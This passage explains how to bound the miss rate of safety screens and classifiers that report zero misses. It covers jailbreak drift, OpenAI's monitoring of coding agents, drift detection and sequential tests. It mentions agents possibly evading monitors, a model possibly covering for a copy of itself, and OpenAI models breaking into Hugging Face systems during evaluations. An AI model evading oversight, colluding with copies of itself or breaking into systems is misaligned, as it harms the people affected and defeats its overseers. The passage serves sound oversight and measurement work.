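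The likely reason is that the hospitals with no deaths performed fewer operations, as the medical news site MDedge reported. If 6% of patients die, a hospital with ten operations has a 54% chance of no deaths, while one with 100 operations has a 0.2% chance. *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?* (Tu and Gilthorpe, 2007) found the same effect in the mortality figures of 152 English hospital trusts, which varied more among small trusts than among large ones. Small trusts are therefore more likely to have the best or worst figures.

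If a screen misses 3% of serious reports, a plant with five such reports a year has an 86% chance of a year with no misses, while a plant with 100 has a 4.8% chance. A list of plants with perfect records will therefore mostly contain plants with few serious reports.

### Changes to the screen, the policy or the stream

Suppose the plant installs a new version of its classifier after 80 of the year's 100 cases. The new version has handled only 20 cases, so the upper bound on its miss rate is 14%. The 3% bound still applies to the average over the year, but the plant wants to know the miss rate of the version it is using now. If the old version missed nothing and the new one misses 14%, the average is 2.8%, and the plant would still record zero misses for the year about one time in twenty.

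A policy change can have a similar effect even if the software stays the same. Suppose the plant widens its definition of a high-consequence report, so that reports of the old kind make up 80% of the new category. The old record contains no information about the other 20%, so the overall miss rate could be as high as 0.8 × 3% + 20%, or about 22%.

The stream can also change by itself. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a language model into ignoring its safety training. The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. If its operator had tested it on 300 jailbreaks at the start and seen no misses, the 1% upper bound on the miss rate would have been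 correct then, but by the end the actual rate would have been more than five times that bound.

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or didn't try to get around it, so the jailbreaks in that study changed for other reasons. People who know about a screen may adapt to it. If plant workers learn that certain words send their reports to a slow committee, they may start to avoid those words. If this affects 10% of serious reports and the screen misses all of them, an upper bound of 3% on the miss rate for the rest becomes about 13% overall.

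Deliberate attackers can also keep trying. At a miss rate of 3% per attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

### OpenAI's record of monitoring its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. A language model (GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time) read the transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and looked for signs that an agent had acted against what its users or developers intended. Over five months, it processed tens of millions of transcripts. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level, and it flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently.

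| What OpenAI reported | What it supports | Missing number |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of millions of transcripts in five months | The monitor ran on a very large stream | Transcripts that contained serious misbehaviour |
| About 1,000 moderate alerts | The monitor flagged fewer than one transcript in 10,000 at this level | Correct alerts, and moderate cases that passed |
| No alerts at the highest severity | The monitor recognised no such case | Its recall on such cases |
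| A flag on every interaction employees reported | It catches cases that employees notice | Interactions they reported |

The absence of alerts at the highest level means only that the monitor caught nothing at that level, though it is easy to mistake for a record of zero misses. Either the agents did nothing that serious or the monitor missed it, and we can't tell which from the transcripts without a separate measurement of recall.

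If the monitor's recall on the most serious cases were measured, finding zero would limit how many such cases the agents could have produced. At 90% recall, finding none rules out more than one case at 95% confidence. At 50% recall, there could have been up to four, and at 10% recall, up to 28. These limits are the same for a thousand transcripts as for tens of millions.

The employee reports are the closest thing in the account to a test of recall, but their value depends on how many there were. The miss rate on such cases could be as high as 45% if there were five reports, but would be below 5% if there were 59.

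An OpenAI researcher who works on the monitoring discussed it online, and a reader objected that employee reports are a weak test because they don't test the monitor against behaviour designed to escape detection. The researcher replied that an agent would first have to come up with such a plan, and that the monitor should see the planning because OpenAI's models seem unable to control their written reasoning. The researcher added that red-teaming the monitor was now a high priority.

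The reply gives a reason to expect high recall, but it isn't a measurement, so in Bayesian terms it belongs in the prior. The objection also applies to capture-recapture, since employees and the monitor may both notice mainly the obvious cases.

Another reader worried that a model might not report misbehaviour by a copy of itself. The researcher agreed that this needs watching and said that several monitors, including older models, check every transcript. Using several monitors helps only to the extent that their misses are independent.

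A zero also depends on how the operator defines the highest severity. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, rated about 2% of them (roughly 170) as severe for each of two kinds of misbehaviour. Its severity scale differs from OpenAI's, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a reader who sees only "none at the highest severity" can't tell whether OpenAI would have rated those sessions at the top of its scale or in the middle.

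Coverage also matters. OpenAI said the monitor read 99.9% of internal coding traffic and the rest came mainly from unusual or local set-ups. In ten million transcripts, that would leave about 10,000 unread, and they would not be a random sample.

The figure also applied only to coding. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during evaluations. The monitors did not run on those evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads.

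OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in. But during the investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitor's recall on the types of behaviour involved. If the current system includes those improvements, the incident is no longer an independent test of it.

### Restarting the count

After a change that could increase misses, the plant should start a new count, but at 100 cases a year it takes seven months to get back to a bound of 5% on the miss rate.

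If the plant only lowers the threshold for flagging or adds a mandatory-review rule, the screen still flags everything it flagged before, so the old record remains valid for the screen. However, reviewers may miss more because they have more flagged cases to read.

For other changes, the plant can run its stored high-consequence reports through the new version. If the new version flags all 100 and the plant did not use them to train or tune it, the bound on the miss rate for reports of that kind is 3% from the first day. The plant then needs the live count only to check whether new reports resemble the old ones.

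Frequent retraining makes stored cases essential. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. It worked as well as weekly retraining with human labels because the jailbreaks changed gradually, although EPRI warns against this kind of training. Piet and colleagues say the method fails on completely new kinds of attack.

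If the plant retrained every week, each version would screen about two high-consequence reports before it was replaced. With no misses in two cases, the upper bound on the miss rate is 78%.

Restarting the count after a miss is different from restarting it after a change. Suppose the plant wants 59 clean cases in a row and restarts its count after each miss. Even a screen with a miss rate of 5% will eventually reach that target, on average after about 390 cases, or four years. A plant that retrains the screen after every miss has a better reason to restart, but its current record will never contain a miss. It should publish the earlier counts too, since retraining may have fixed only the fault the plant knew about.

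### Tests for drift

A plant's operators won't always know that its stream has changed. Drift tests check for changes in the classifier's scores, which are available immediately and need no labels.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor of this kind on four safety classifiers. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equally large reference set from the start of the stream. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each set at or below that score. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic. If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are at or below 0.1, the statistic is at least 0.3. To set the alarm level, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts and recorded the highest statistic in each. The alarm sounds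 when the statistic exceeds the 97th percentile of those values.

Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks from public collections. A run counted as a success if the alarm sounded after the change and stayed quiet on a control stream with no change. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. With the window of 100 scores, it detected the change after 40 prompts on average.

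The alarm eventually sounded in all 800 runs. The 106 failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the control stream. On control streams of 500 prompts, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. A plant with 10,000 reports a year would go through the equivalent of 20 such streams. If they are independent, its chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 33% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one.

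More varied harmless traffic also set off the alarm. One classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong combined ordinary prompts with code, creative writing and longer conversations. Recalibrating the alarm on a representative mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%.

The 86.8% is of little use for judging whether the monitor would notice a rising miss rate. In most runs the stream switched from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which would change the scores sharply even if the classifier still worked perfectly. Leong states that the experiment tests whether the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

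Changes are harder to detect when they affect a smaller share of the stream. In simulations, the KS monitor needed a 20% share to detect the change four times out of five. CUSUM and EWMA, which add up small deviations over time, reached that detection rate at 4%, the smallest share tested, but needed more than 900 items. Leong does not claim that CUSUM would work on mixed traffic, because two runs of that test gave conflicting results. At the example plant, only 1% of reports are high-consequence, so even if all of them changed at once, the affected share would be a quarter of the smallest one tested.

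Drift that causes misses may not change the scores much, because a dangerous item that the screen misses gets a low score, as a harmless one does. Leong streamed 22 harmful prompts that an attack had altered until one classifier scored them as safe. That classifier's monitor failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. The small number of prompts was part of the reason, since a monitor on another classifier detected them in only 14 of 40 runs, even though that classifier scored most of them as dangerous.

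A drift alarm also doesn't measure the new miss rate. Leong tried to restore a conformal guarantee without new labels by giving more weight to old labelled examples that resembled the new items. This had almost no effect for three of the four classifiers, because the software could distinguish old items from new ones so easily that it gave every old example the same minimum weight.

Reducing the classifiers' internal data to 32 numbers per item helped in one test, on collected jailbreaks. The target was for the system's set of possible labels to include the true label in 90% of cases. For Llama Guard, this share rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. But Leong did not measure how often the set would have contained both labels, leaving the decision to people. An operator whose alarm sounds should therefore collect and label new cases, and treat the old bound as invalid until then.

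### Tests that allow continuous checking

A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single planned check. If the plant repeats the test on new data every month, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Sequential tests let the plant check after every case and stop at any time.

One kind of sequential test works like a series of bets. Suppose the plant wants to show that its miss rate is below 1%. It starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each high-consequence case, bets that the screen will catch it. The odds are fair for a miss rate of exactly 1%. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the plant can't expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that its $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20. So if the $1 grows to $20, the plant can claim a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence, no matter how often it checked the results along the way.

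The plant can choose how much to bet:

| Stake on each case | After a catch, multiply by | After a miss, multiply by | Catches needed with no miss | Catches needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.0101 | 0 | 299 | impossible |
| Half | 1.00505 | 0.5 | 595 | 733 |

Betting everything requires 299 cases, the same as the ordinary zero-miss formula. The plant can therefore check a clean count as often as it likes, if it fixed the starting point in advance and gives up the claim after the first miss. Betting half lets the test survive a miss but needs about twice as many cases. The fixed plan that allows one miss needs only 473 cases in total, so tolerating a miss takes more cases when the plant can check at any time.

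Leong used a betting test to look for drift. It detected the change in all 120 streams and gave no false alarms on 40 unchanged ones. Leong notes that 40 streams are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 5% from zero. The test's guarantee also requires the true average score under normal conditions, which Leong had to estimate from 500 scores. In simulations, using the estimate raised the false-alarm rate from at most 0.8% to as much as 4.5%.

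An earlier version of the paper claimed that the betting test detected weak changes better than the KS monitor did. Leong withdrew this claim because the KS monitor did at least as well when both methods were given the same reference data.

Sequential tests correct only for repeated checking. If nine out of ten misses go unnoticed, the plant will win bets it should have lost.

### What a zero-miss statement should disclose

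Anyone who publishes a record of zero misses should give readers enough information to calculate the bound and judge whether it applies:

- the number of high-consequence cases, in total and in each grave category, and how many separate events they came from
- how a miss would have come to light, including the size of any audit and the share of known misses that such checks usually find
- the start and end dates, when and why the operator chose them, and the results of any other screens or periods it could have reported
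- the versions of the classifier, threshold and policy in use, with the dates of any changes
- the upper bound on the miss rate, its confidence level and the assumptions behind it.

For the example plant, such a statement might read: "From 1 January to 31 December 2025, version 3 of our screen flagged all 100 high-consequence reports known to us. They concerned 40 separate faults. We chose the dates in advance and made no changes during the year. Experts reread a random 10% of the reports that passed and found no misses. At 95% confidence, the screen missed no more than 28 reports, a miss rate of at most 22%, assuming that the experts recognised every miss they read." If the plant had looked for misses in every passed report and found none, the same 100 catches would have supported a much lower limit on the miss rate.
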